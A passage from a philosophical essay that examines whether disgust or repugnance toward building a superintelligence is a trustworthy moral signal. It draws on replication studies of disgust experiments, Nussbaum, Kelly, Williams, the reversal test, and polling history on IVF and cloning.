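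Even 0.11 may be too high, because a participant seated at a greasy desk might be annoyed, and annoyance might make her harsher even if she felt no disgust. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues rejected Landy and Goodwin's conclusions in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, and Landy and Goodwin (2015) defended them in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. The objection has some merit, since the uncorrected average is above zero and disgust also seemed to make people slightly harsher about innocent acts such as choosing discussion topics (0.21, from only thirteen experiments).

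Tastes and smells had produced the largest effects, so a bitter drink was a promising way to test whether disgust affects moral judgment. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and two colleagues gave 57 people a herbal bitter, fruit punch or water, and those who drank the bitter judged more harshly than the water drinkers by 1.09 standard deviations. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 people, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust on average. But the average wrongness ratings, out of 100, were 70.7 after the bitter, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. The punch drinkers judged most harshly, which is evidence against disgust explaining the small gap between the bitter and the water.

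That project did not repeat the hypnosis or dirty-desk experiments. But Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested 1,412 people in two samples and also found no direct effect of disgust, even among people sensitive to their bodily states.

The surveys that linked being easily disgusted with opposition to GM food and mind uploading also need re-examining. Easily disgusted people do tend to make harsher moral judgements. But according to *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019), sensitivity to many other feelings is also linked to extreme judgements, including about matters unrelated to morality. Some people may simply react strongly and choose answers at the ends of the scale.

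### May's argument, and why it cuts both ways

May concludes that disgust is mostly irrelevant to moral judgement and compares it to tiredness. People judge a misdeed slightly differently when the description is hard to read. In one experiment, people also accepted 8.36 statements about geography as true when the print was clear and 8.09 when it was faint, but nobody would say that legibility is part of our understanding of geography. May calls such effects performance errors, lapses that do not reflect what a person understands, like a slip of the tongue by someone who knows the right word.

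May contrasts the effect of disgust with that of intention. Fiery Cushman asked people about a welder who burns her partner's hand, and varied whether she meant to do it. Her intention moved average ratings of wrongness from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. Disgust makes people a little harsher at most, and the experiments give little sign that it turns approval into condemnation. May concludes that disgust plays no part in people's ordinary grasp of right and wrong, and so cannot be the source of wisdom that Kass takes it to be.

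May's evidence has a gap, because all of these experiments used disgust from a source unrelated to what people were judging. In them, a nasty drink hardly affected what people thought of a corrupt politician. Kass is interested in the disgust that an act itself arouses, and the experiments did not test what people would think of cannibalism if it no longer disgusted them. Kass could even welcome the failed replications, since a moral sense that responded to every bad smell would be a poor guide.

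Critics of repugnance should be less pleased with May than they might expect. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, use the hypnosis and dirty-desk experiments against Kass, on the ground that disgust from irrelevant causes can pollute a moral judgement, though they advise caution about the results. The replications leave that charge with little support. May himself thinks his argument combines well with those of Martha Nussbaum and the philosopher Daniel Kelly, who regard disgust as morally unreliable. It does so only as a fallback: disgust has almost no influence on verdicts, and where it has some, the influence is bad. Nobody can consistently dismiss opposition to superintelligence as a product of disgust while also holding that disgust produces hardly any opposition to anything. (Disgust towards groups of people raises separate worries about prejudice.)

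May argues against the claim that disgust justifies moral intuitions. He does not deny that people can be justified in a moral intuition they cannot fully explain. His argument therefore does not count against the intuition of someone who feels no disgust but is sure that creating a superintelligence would be wrong. Whether anyone should trust that intuition depends on how the person formed it.

### When an intuition deserves trust

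The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions by feel. In a joint 2009 paper on where their views differed, they found that they mostly agreed. Both would trust an intuition when the person's surroundings are regular enough to contain patterns and she has had long practice with good feedback. A veteran fire commander who senses that a floor is about to collapse meets these conditions, but someone who picks stocks by instinct does not, even after long experience, because share prices are too erratic. Kahneman and Klein also warned against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, which is a reason not to read much into the strength of Kass's horror.

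Nobody has anything close to a trained intuition about superintelligence, because no one has built one, let alone judged a hundred such projects and then learned which judgments were wrong. An engineer who feels that a superior mind would be glorious has had no more practice at this than a truck driver who feels that it would be monstrous. A critic who demands training only from the truck driver is therefore favoring the engineer's side.

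But the conditions may be too demanding for ethics. A nurse who suspects that a baby has an infection can soon check with a blood test, but no test can show whether it was wrong to mislead the baby's parents. If moral intuitions need feedback as good as a blood test, then none of them meet the conditions, including the intuition that we should save a drowning child.

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), whose title plays on Haidt's, the philosopher Peter Railton argued that emotional responses belong to a learning system that builds expectations about how actions turn out and revises them with experience. We get rough feedback on our moral choices from a friend's hurt silence, gratitude years later, or our own regret. An intuition can therefore reflect more information than a person can state. People who condemn Julie and Mark may be responding to the risk the pair took, which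 a good outcome doesn't excuse, just as getting home safely doesn't excuse driving drunk.

McConnell and Kennett discuss a case that supports Railton's view but also shows its limits. Emily, a character invented by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she feels restless and sad, and quits, thinking she is being lazy. Years later she sees that the work never suited her and that her feelings were right. In McConnell and Kennett's alternative ending, Emily realises that her restlessness came from stereotypes about women in science, which she now rejects, and she regrets leaving. Her feelings on the day she quit are the same in both versions, so she could not have known from them alone whether they were right. A person who recoils from superintelligence has the same problem, and may not live to find out.

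Joshua Greene, whose brain scans Singer relied on, would tell her to set the reaction aside. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional responses, which work well on problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared them for. He says we should reason through unfamiliar problems in manual mode, because an untrained response would be right only by extraordinary luck. Superintelligence seems to be a clear example of an unfamiliar problem. Greene also treats persistent disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity, and Americans disagree about superintelligence.

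However, deliberate reasoning, which Greene calls manual mode, also depends on intuitions. Someone who reasons about whether humans should go on making their own decisions needs a view about how much that matters, and she will probably get it from intuitions about ordinary life. Greene's rule gives her grounds to distrust a shudder at the word "superintelligence", but it is much less clear that she should distrust her sense that running her own life matters.

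McConnell and Kennett argue that moral judgment needs both intuition and reflection. They borrow from the philosopher Karen Jones a distinction between creatures that merely track reasons and those that also respond to them as reasons. A shark's instincts usually lead it to food, but it will keep taking baited hooks because it cannot correct itself. A trainee surgeon can recognize that her disgust at blood, which once protected her from disease, is now in the way, and with practice it fades. On this account, repugnance can be a good guide even when it conflicts with argument, if reflection has trained it. McConnell and Kennett think our intuitions about a new technology are almost by definition untrained, so repugnance towards it may justify caution but cannot end the discussion.

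They add that people often need more time and experience before they judge. This is sensible advice about most inventions, but it is harder to follow with a superintelligence, because the experience would come only after someone had built one, perhaps irreversibly. The surgeon also knew that losing her disgust was an improvement because she could see her patients recover. People who simply got used to increasingly capable AI systems would have no such assurance.

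Rebecca Roache and Steve Clarke reached a similar view in a 2009 article on human enhancement. They accepted that intuitions are often reliable, but argued that many of the intuitions people cite against enhancement are open to known biases, so opponents cannot expect others to defer to those intuitions without examining them. They added that opponents who refuse to discuss the reasons behind their intuitions make themselves less relevant to policy. So someone who finds superintelligence repugnant should spell out what bothers her, as Midgley advised, and check it for bias, which she can do before anyone builds it.

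### Old experience and a new kind of mind

A defender of the argument from repugnance can accept all these conditions and still deny that superintelligence is wholly unfamiliar. People have long experience of domination, dependence on others, and being superseded by someone better. They have also had feedback on it, from subjects who rebelled and from parents who hated losing control of their own money. A woman who grew up in a town where one company owned the houses, the shops and the newspaper might be wary of relying on a superintelligence because the prospect reminds her of that town. Her reaction would then come from a well-trained intuition, although its object is new.

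This is a good reply to Greene because it shows that a problem that is unfamiliar under one description can be familiar under another. Its strength depends on how close the resemblances are, and domination is the weakest of them. A safe superintelligence would stay under human control, so it would not be anybody's master, though the people who controlled it might be. We would then have strong historical reasons for alarm, but about power held by a few people, which is possible without a superior mind and which a different form of ownership might prevent.

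Dependence is a closer match, since a system could obey every instruction and still leave people helpless without it. But most of us rely on surgeons and engineers whose work we could never check, and we do not feel degraded by it. People usually resent dependence only when they cannot leave it, or when it spreads until little remains for them to do, and a superintelligence might create either condition.

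People already have some experience of being surpassed by machines. Computers overtook the best chess players in the late 1990s, and people still play chess with enthusiasm. But the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, describing AI as an entity that could not be defeated. Lee and the chess players could still find meaning elsewhere, which would be harder if a mind surpassed humans at nearly everything.

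Anyone who defends this reply also moves away from Kass's position. Once the woman from the company town can say that she fears losing any way out, her reason is no longer beyond words, and other people can examine it. Her intuition may still add a sense of proportion. Having lived there, she may have a better sense of how much harm such dependence does than she could convey by argument.

Researchers could test whether opponents' repugnance comes from experience of dependence by describing a safe superintelligence to several groups. They would tell one group that it only answers scientists' questions and another that it runs the hospitals, the courts and the national budget. Other groups would get the same descriptions with a metallic voice and red eyes added. If the repugnance comes from experience of dependence, people should find the system that runs the country far more repellent. If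 they find both systems equally repellent, but more so with the voice and eyes, their reaction probably comes from films.

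## Checking for prejudice

When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between black and white people, in 1958, 4% approved. Approval did not reach a majority until 1997, and it was 94% in 2021. Many of the earlier opponents probably felt something very like the repugnance Kass describes. They thought such marriages crossed a natural boundary. The Virginia judge in the case of Richard and Mildred Loving thought so too, and wrote that God had put the races on separate continents because he did not intend them to mix.

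No poll has found opposition to superintelligence nearly that broad. So neither the number of people who recoil from it nor the strength of their feeling can show that they are not prejudiced. Prejudice here means thinking less of someone because of the kind of being they are, without good reason.

### Nussbaum on disgust and the animal body

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of *Hiding from Humanity*, Nussbaum (2004) explains how disgust at dirt can become disgust at people. She starts from experiments in which Paul Rozin had people sniff two vials of the same smelly substance. They usually liked the smell if they thought it was cheese, and found it repellent if they thought it was faeces. People will also eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is removed, but they refuse even a sterilised cockroach. Disgust therefore depends mostly on what people believe a thing is, and it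 can persist after any danger is gone.

Nussbaum thinks disgust involves the belief that contact with its object would contaminate us and make us base. Faeces, corpses and most bodily fluids disgust people everywhere because they remind us that we are animals who will die and rot. Tears are an exception, presumably because people think of them as uniquely human. Disgust then spreads by contact and resemblance. People refuse juice that a dead cockroach has touched, and fudge shaped like dog faeces even though they know it is fudge.

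Almost anything looks like something foul or has touched it, so societies can largely decide how far disgust extends. Many have extended it to people, including Jews, women, gay men and the lowest Hindu castes. Nussbaum thinks a dominant group uses such people as a "buffer zone" between itself and its own animal nature, seeing them as smelly and slimy so that it can see itself as free of those traits. Children start doing this at about seven, when they pretend to pick bugs off an unpopular classmate with a folded paper toy.

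Nussbaum concludes that disgust is never a good reason to make a practice illegal. Kass has no test for telling the crucial cases, in which he thinks disgust is wise, from the rest. Without one, Nussbaum points out, he cannot say why the old disgust at Jews and mixed-race couples was not wisdom too. In *Discussing Disgust*, Sanchez's interview with her for the magazine Reason, she explains that anger is different. A parent whose child has been murdered can give you reasons to share her anger, but a man who finds gay men disgusting has none to offer for his disgust.

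The history in this argument is hard to dispute, but the psychology is more speculative. Nussbaum relies partly on Freud and the psychoanalytic writer Ernest Becker for the idea that people are fleeing their own mortality, which is hard to test. Corpses and faeces also carry disease, and that may be enough to explain why they disgust people.

Her theory also fits superintelligence badly, because computers don't excrete or rot. Someone who longed not to be an animal ought to find a mind without a body attractive, and might hope to become one by uploading herself. If the wish to escape the body distorts anyone's judgement about superintelligence, it may be the judgement of people who are enthusiastic about creating it.

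### Kelly on poisons, parasites and tribes

Daniel Kelly's book *Yuck!* (2011) proposes a different origin for disgust. As he summarizes it in *Disgust, Racism and the Moral-Conventional Distinction* (2015), disgust combines two mechanisms that other animals have separately, one that rejects bad food and one that keeps the animal away from likely sources of infection. Disgust shows plainly on the face and spreads easily from person to person, so a child can learn what to avoid without first falling ill.

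Kelly's "co-opt thesis" is that human groups later came to use the disgust system to enforce their norms and to tell members from outsiders. Groups needed ways to do both as they became more complicated, and disgust was already good at spreading an aversion through a group. Someone who broke a purity rule, or belonged to a tribe with different rules, could then seem tainted as well as wrong or foreign.

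From this history Kelly concludes that disgust should have no weight in deciding whether something is morally acceptable. He and Nicolae Morar later argued in *Against the Yuck Factor* (2014) that it is unfit for any moral or social role. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Kelly's book *Yuck! The Nature and Moral Significance of Disgust* sets out his main reasons. Disgust evolved to be triggered easily, because refusing good meat harmed our ancestors less than eating bad meat. Moral disgust follows whatever norms prevail locally, so it may reflect only where a person grew up. It also easily leads people from judging others wrong to treating them as dirty and less than human.

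Disgust can be evidence of wrongness even if it has a hair trigger. Suppose people recoil from eight in ten wrongful acts and four in ten harmless ones (these numbers are also invented). They are often disgusted by harmless acts, but disgust is still twice as likely when an act is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is two. Kelly needs his point about local norms to bring the ratio down to one. If a society is as likely to teach disgust at harmless acts as at wrongful ones, disgust is not evidence that an act is wrong. That sounds right for food taboos, but less so for revulsion at torturing children.

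Superintelligence is also a hard case for Kelly's account, because no society had an established norm against building one that parents could have taught by grimacing. The reviewer, Tom Cochrane, found Kelly's sceptical conclusion highly persuasive but complained that the book leaves unclear how disgust first attaches to a new kind of object. Anyone who uses Kelly's account to debunk repugnance towards superintelligence has to explain this. They might say that people have extended an older rule against playing God, or that hostility to AI has become a sign of membership in some political group. Pollsters could test the second explanation by checking whether people's repugnance changes when their party changes its position.

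### What the studies of attitudes to groups show

Both philosophers would expect people who are easily disgusted to be more prejudiced. *Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Intuitive Disapproval of Gays* (Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) tested this indirectly. Participants read about a man whose behaviour had the side effect of causing gay men to kiss in public, and were asked whether he had intentionally encouraged it. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, so the question can detect disapproval they would not admit to. Participants who were more easily disgusted were more likely to say he had intentionally encouraged the kissing.

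The result has not replicated well. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project. According to the entry *Disgust sensitivity predicts intuitive disapproval of gays* in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, they found that the link between disgust and the answers was barely stronger for gay kissing than for kissing in general.

Studies that ask people openly about their attitudes give steadier results. Kiss, Morrison and Morrison's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Disgust and Prejudice* combined 17 studies of heterosexual people's prejudice towards gay men, with 7,322 participants. The average effect for disgust sensitivity was 0.64 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Differences in how easily people are disgusted would then account for roughly 9% of the variation in their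 prejudice. PsyPost's *Large study indicates disgust sensitivity is linked to prejudice toward gay men* describes a survey of 11,200 heterosexual adults in 31 countries that found small but statistically significant links.

So the connection is probably real, but it does not show that disgust produced the prejudice. May, who thinks that disgust hardly affects moral judgement, would say that many people are disgusted by gay men because they already disapprove of them. Being easily disgusted is also not simply a mark of bigotry. *The Association Between Disgust Sensitivity and Negative Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 452 Chinese undergraduates. The more easily disgusted students had more negative attitudes to homosexuality, but they also had stronger moral concerns in general, including concern about care for others.

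Gallup's series recorded only approval, and a person can disapprove of a marriage without feeling disgust. Like Caplan's list of errors, it also leaves out the cases where repugnance was right, so it cannot show how often repugnance misleads.

The series does count against Kass's argument that repugnance is more credible when people of all kinds share it. Agreement is good evidence only when people reach it independently. White Americans in 1958 differed in religion, income and politics, but most had grown up with the same racial hierarchy. Opponents of superintelligence also vary in many ways, but most have presumably seen some of the same films, so their agreement may not be independent either.

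### Whether disgust can be the right response

In *The Response Model of Moral Disgust* (2018), the philosopher Alexandra Plakias objects that the appeal to history would also count against guilt, anger, pride and moral conviction. These have led people to do terrible things too, and few philosophers want to give up all of them. She thinks both sides misunderstand what disgust does. Kass and Kelly disagree about whether it is good evidence that an act is wrong, but Plakias thinks it normally comes after someone has judged the act wrong and communicates that judgement to others.

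Plakias starts from the fact that people copy one another, which helps them learn quickly but also spreads bad behaviour. If several people jump a queue, others soon stop waiting their turn. A look of disgust stops this by keeping the disgusted person from joining in, punishing the offender, and warning onlookers. Plakias therefore holds that disgust is fitting when someone violates a norm that the disgusted person endorses and the violation is likely to spread. On her view, disgust at homosexuality is unfitting even in people who condemn it, because sexual orientation is not contagious. She suggests that disgust at cloning may be fitting, since attitudes to it can spread while the law is still catching up.

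Building superintelligence could easily meet Plakias's second condition, because AI companies watch and copy one another. Disgust at it would then be fitting for someone who already believes that nobody should create a superior mind. But the conditions, as Plakias states them, do not test whether that nom is correct. A segregationist's disgust at a mixed marriage might also meet them, since he endorsed the norm that it broke and such marriages did become more common. Her defence therefore gives Kass very little support. If disgust follows a moral judgement, widespread disgust at superintelligence in a poll would show that many people had judged it wrong, and we would still need to ask why.

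Other defenders think that disgust often finds the right targets. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues in *Foul Behavior* that people frequently feel it towards cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, that these wrongs really do spread, and that critics have not shown disgust to be worse than other moral emotions. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, wants progressives to turn disgust against cruelty. Nussbaum replies that talk of moral corruption is often a screen for the older, bodily kind of disgust. Even when it isn't, she thinks that disgust makes people want to run away, whereas anger makes them want to put something right. (When American politicians disgust her, she told Sanchez, she imagines moving to Finland.)

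*Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable*, an opinion article in Scientific American, casts doubt on whether people can train their disgust towards real wrongs. Medical students lose their disgust at touching cold bodies in the dissection room, but remain just as disgusted at touching the warm body of someone who has recently died. Mothers mind the smell of soiled nappies less, but mainly those of their own baby. The article suggests that people can still learn to control a reaction, for example by deciding beforehand to relax and be friendly when they meet someone from a group that disgusts them. Nobody has yet tested this method on moral disgust. Nussbaum is more hopeful about children, who do not feel disgust at other races unless someone teaches them to, which may explain part of the change that Gallup recorded.

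### Errors about persons and errors about acts

Defenders of repugnance can also reply that it has misled us most badly about people rather than acts. Eyewitnesses are worse at recognising strangers of another race than of their own, but a witness who picks out the wrong man may still be right that she saw a stabbing. Similarly, repugnance might be a hopeless guide when we judge Jews or gay men and still be a fair guide when we judge cruelty.

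This reply is useful, although the line between persons and acts is less clear than it looks. Opponents of interracial marriage would have said that they objected to an act, but a wedding between two white people didn't repel them, so their objection was to who was marrying whom. Cruelty to a prisoner, by contrast, ought to repel us whoever the guard and the prisoner are. If it repels us only when the prisoner is one of our own, our repugnance is faulty too.

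Unease at superintelligence does fairly well on this test. It is directed at a project, and the people responsible are mostly rich and powerful, so they are not an obvious target for the kind of contempt Nussbaum describes. But people have persecuted minorities for their supposed power as well as their supposed filth, and they could easily redirect old slanders about a secret group that controls the world at the owners of AI companies. An opponent who would hate the same project less if its engineers had a different ethnicity or religion is prejudiced, however good the other arguments against the project may be.

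### Prejudice against artificial minds

The superintelligence itself could also be a victim of prejudice. If it had moral status, people who recoiled from it merely because it was a machine might be wronging it as earlier generations wronged Jews and mixed-race couples.

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) use "substratism" to mean prejudice against AIs for their non-biological make-up. They surveyed 300 Americans and found that substratism was among the strongest predictors of how much moral consideration people gave to AIs, along with being a science fiction fan, believing that technology can have something like a spirit, and having positive feelings about AIs. The link with substratism is not very surprising, because the two measures are nearly the same: someone who thinks that silicon beings matter less will naturally show them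 less concern.

Someone who doubts that any computer can feel pain may be mistaken, but the doubt alone doesn't make her prejudiced. She would be prejudiced if she became convinced that a computer was in agony and still thought its agony counted for nothing because of what it was made of. Repugnance could make such a mistake more likely. According to a Times Higher Education review of *Yuck! The Nature and Moral Significance of Disgust*, brain areas involved in dealing with other people fail to activate when someone finds another person disgusting. People who found an artificial mind revolting might likewise fail to notice that it was a mind.

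Pauketat and Anthis cite experiments in which robots that outperformed humans at mental and physical tasks made people feel threatened. Part of the repugnance towards a superior mind could therefore be resentment of a rival group that does better than ours. This resentment fits superintelligence more closely than Nussbaum's fear of the animal body does. It differs from a reasonable fear of losing one's job, since a person could feel it towards a system that took nothing from her.

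An objection to creating a being does not have to express a low opinion of it. Many people who would ban sentient AI may want to protect it from mistreatment by companies. Someone can also oppose creating a superintelligence because of what its makers would impose on everyone else. The objection becomes prejudiced when it depends on the being's worth. Some people said that mixed marriages were wrong because the children would be degraded. They claimed to object to what the parents did, but their objection rested on contempt for the children.

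### Williams and loyalty to humanity

Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, gives grounds for thinking that it would not be prejudiced to want humans to stay in charge, even if a superintelligence had moral status and would govern the world kindly. Singer and others had compared favouring our own species to racism, but Williams argued that the two work differently. Racists seldom think that "he's white" is a complete reason for anything, so they add false claims about the intelligence or character of other races. But "she's a human being" can be a complete reason to help someone. It does not depend on a claim that humans are cleverer or better than other creatures, or that they matter most to the universe, since Williams thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter.

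Williams tested this with stories about aliens. In one, kindly creatures whose faces seem to crawl with worms want to live close beside us. In another, the aliens are pleasant to look at, benevolent and far better than we are at running peaceful societies. To keep the peace, they will painlessly remove our prejudices and as much of our culture as they find necessary. Williams doubted that we would have to side with these aliens on principle, and thought "Which side are you on?" would be a proper question to ask anyone who did.

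Singer answered in 2009 that people have always used this question in wars and racial conflicts to silence anyone who asks what is right. Julian Savulescu, who considered how ordinary humans should treat beings with enhanced abilities, also denied that moral standing comes from belonging to our species. Their objection seems correct about suffering. The fact that the aliens aren't human would be a poor reason to ignore any pain they felt, and the same would hold for an artificial mind.

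But the critics have not shown that we must hand over our affairs to anyone who would manage them better. A colony can demand independence from competent rulers without thinking that the rulers are a lower form of life. Similarly, someone can grant a superintelligence full moral status and still not want it to govern her. She also wrongs no existing machine by opposing the creation of a superintelligence, whereas the laws against mixed marriage wronged living couples. Williams's second story therefore supports the reconstruction's claim that people are right to value deciding how they live. The first is more of a warning, because disgust at the worms may explain much of our reaction to it.

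### Signs of prejudice in this case

Caplan expects people to lose their repugnance towards new things as they get used to them, and the example of mixed marriage suggests that prejudice can fade like this. Fading repugnance towards AI would be harder to interpret, because companies can design a system to be liked. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed in 2025 that designers should make AI systems evoke emotions that fit the systems' real capacities and moral status. A designer can fail by giving a cute face and a pleading voice to a program that feels nothing, or by giving a bland interface to one that suffers. If a company made its superintelligence charming and the public stopped recoiling, the change would reflect the system's charm and would not show whether building it was wrong.

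Researchers would learn more by varying one feature of a safe superintelligence at a time, as in the test with the metallic voice and red eyes. For each version, they would ask people how repelled they are and whether creating it would be wrong.

| What the researchers vary | Result that suggests prejudice | Result that suggests a better reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ethnicity or religion of its engineers | Some engineers make the project more repellent than others do. | The engineers' background makes no difference. |
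| Its appearance and voice | People condemn the project only when the system looks or sounds strange. | They condemn it equally in every version. |
| Whether it can suffer | People agree that it can suffer but say that its suffering doesn't matter. | They want it treated well, or oppose creating it for its own sake. |
| Whether it is a machine or an enhanced human with the same abilities | People object only to the machine, and can say nothing except that it is a machine. | They object to both, or can explain why the difference matters. |

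The last comparison needs the most care. Someone loyal to humanity in Williams's sense might accept the enhanced human and reject the machine, because the enhanced human would have grown up among us and shared our lives. Her answer about suffering would help show whether this was loyalty or contempt. If she would protect both from pain equally readily, she does not think less of the machine for being a machine.

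## Checking for attachment to the status quo

According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In August 1978, days after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Gallup found 60% in favour of the procedure. Critics of Kass often cite this history to argue that people recoil from what is new and stop when it becomes familiar, so the recoil shows only that the thing was unfamiliar. If people recoil from new things whether or not those things are wrong, then unease about superintelligence, which is extremely unfamiliar, is hardly evidence of anything.

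A related worry is status-quo bias, a preference for how things are just because they are that way. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. When researchers offered them six combinations of reliability and price, 60.2% of those with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% kept their unreliable supply and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Some households may have had good reasons to keep their existing service (a family used to blackouts might own a generator), but it's hard to believe that the two groups had such opposite needs.

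### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for someone who thinks that raising some quantity, such as human intelligence, would make the world worse. She should ask whether lowering it would make the world better. If she thinks either change would be bad, she has to explain why the present level is the best one, and if she can't, she is probably biased towards the status quo. They meant the test for judgements about consequences, but we can also try it on a feeling. A man who is repelled by the idea of machines far more capable than today's could imagine a law that made all machines far less capable, so that none could translate a letter or find a tumour on a scan. If that repels him just as much, he may be recoiling from any departure from what he knows.

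Some opponents of superintelligence would easily pass this test because they would be glad if today's AI were less capable. Bostrom and Ord allow that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes letting parents choose their children's genes, may pass for a similar reason, since he seems to think parents already control their children too much. Another opponent might say she cares about how much control people have over their own lives. She would like them to have more than they do now, so she isn't defending the present level either.

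Kass has handled such questions less well. The President's Council on Bioethics, under his leadership, warned in 2003 that much longer lives might be worth less, but added that it neither wanted shorter lives nor thought the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council then dropped the subject without explaining why a change in either direction would be bad. Kass was also evasive when his friend asked him to imagine that humans had always reproduced asexually.

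Failing the test doesn't prove bias. For example, switching to the metric system might be more trouble than it's worth for the United States, even though inches aren't ideal. Bostrom and Ord also leave open whether some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences, which is the main question about a safe superintelligence. And they concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to include the best value. Superintelligence would be an enormous change, so we have little reason to suspect bias in someone who dislikes both it and the idea of giving up computers.

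### What happened with IVF and heart transplants

The history of IVF helps Kass's critics less than the two polls suggest. Harris asked about God's will, and a person can think something is against God's will without being repelled by it. *Gallup Brain* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that Gallup asked people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let otherwise childless couples have a baby. Only 28% were opposed, and 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they needed it. Because the questions differed, we can't measure how far opinion moved between 1969 and 1978.

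It is also unclear whether most people had much revulsion to overcome. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* says the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, brought joy and wonder, and criticises some people for trying to rewrite this history when they faced public opposition to cloning and designer babies. The organisation itself opposes human cloning, but the 1978 poll supports it on this point. Gallup finished interviewing on August 7, thirteen days after the birth, so people had little time to get used to IVF. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, which presents IVF as a case of fading fear, also says that the hostile press coverage of 1978 did not represent public opinion.

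By then, Louise Brown had been born healthy. Doctors had disagreed about whether the cells would still produce a normal child after being handled, and she was the first evidence that they could. Some of the people who changed their minds had presumably only been afraid for the child. Support then rose more slowly. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, an Australian study of two decades of polls, found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

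People still object to the loss of embryos in IVF. A survey of the debate in the 1979 appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* cites two critics who pointed out that researchers had lost about 200 transferred embryos before they succeeded with Louise Brown. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) reported that most American adults wanted to protect access to IVF, but a quarter wanted to make it illegal to destroy embryos created in the process. Gallup has found that 49% think destroying frozen IVF embryos is morally acceptable and 43% think it is wrong. The complaint about embryos concerns something specific that still happens in clinics, and it has faded much less than the complaint that IVF was unnatural.

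Heart transplantation followed a similar course after a worse start. Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart in Cape Town in December 1967, and his patient lived for eighteen days. Surgeons elsewhere quickly tried the operation, but most of their patients soon died, and most hospitals gave it up until better anti-rejection drugs arrived in the 1980s. People who were uneasy about cutting the heart out of one person to put it in another therefore also had a practical reason to object, which weakened as patients began to survive.

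Decades of familiarity with transplants have not made every use of organs acceptable in the United States, where selling them is still illegal. In *The Ethics of Cloning*, Kass (2001) told a congressional committee that the country forbids this trade even though a market would increase the supply.

### How Kass came to tolerate IVF

Kass was an early opponent of IVF. In *Making Babies* (1972), he considered new powers over human reproduction and concluded, as he recalled in Kass (1979), that it would be foolish to acquire and use them. He also worried about the embryos, although he admitted he was unsure of their moral status.

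IVF babies existed by the time of *A Conversation with Dr. Leon Kass* (Kass, 1979), in which Kass asked wider questions, such as whether the government should support morally questionable research. In his 1997 essay on cloning, he still thought IVF had begun to turn begetting into manufacture, and he called donated sperm and embryos "not altogether unproblematic". But he no longer asked for a ban on IVF, and wrote that he drew the line at cloning.

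Kass may have got used to IVF like everyone else. He could have replied that IVF may have been a mistake that it was too late to undo, since he argued in the same essay that people sometimes discover that a precedent was bad only when they see where it leads. But he did not say which of his early objections, if any, had turned out to be wrong, so we cannot judge whether he had learned something about IVF or had merely stopped noticing what used to trouble him. Answering that question might have helped him decide how far to trust his repugnance at cloning.

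### Repugnance that did not fade

Gallup found that 88% of Americans thought human cloning morally wrong in 1997, the year scientists announced the birth of Dolly, and the same share thought so in May 2001. If people simply got used to new things, that share should have fallen. Kass complained in 2001 that discussion of human cloning had already gone from "Yuck" to "Oh?" to "Gee whiz" to "Why not?", which may have been true of journalists but wasn't true of the public.

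Gallup has repeated the question almost every year since. The share of Americans who find human cloning morally acceptable was 7% in 2001, peaked at 16% in 2018, and was 9% in May 2026, when 86% called it wrong. Opposition is common among both Republicans and Democrats.

A critic can reply that nobody is known to have cloned a person, so the public has not had the chance to get used to human clones. This is fair, but it doesn't explain the figures for animal cloning. Scientists have cloned sheep, cows, horses and dogs, and companies sell the service to pet owners, yet the share of Americans who find animal cloning acceptable rose from 31% in 2001 to 40% in 2018, then fell to 27% in 2026. Most people have probably never met a cloned dog, or would not know if they had, so they may be less used to animal cloning than its age suggests. The latest fall may also have little to do with cloning,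 because Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that Americans also became less accepting of birth control and gambling that year.

Medical testing on animals is a clearer example, because it was familiar long before Gallup asked about it. Gallup found that almost two-thirds of Americans thought it morally acceptable in 2001. Acceptance then dropped steadily, to 45% by 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so familiarity evidently doesn't always make people more comfortable with a practice.

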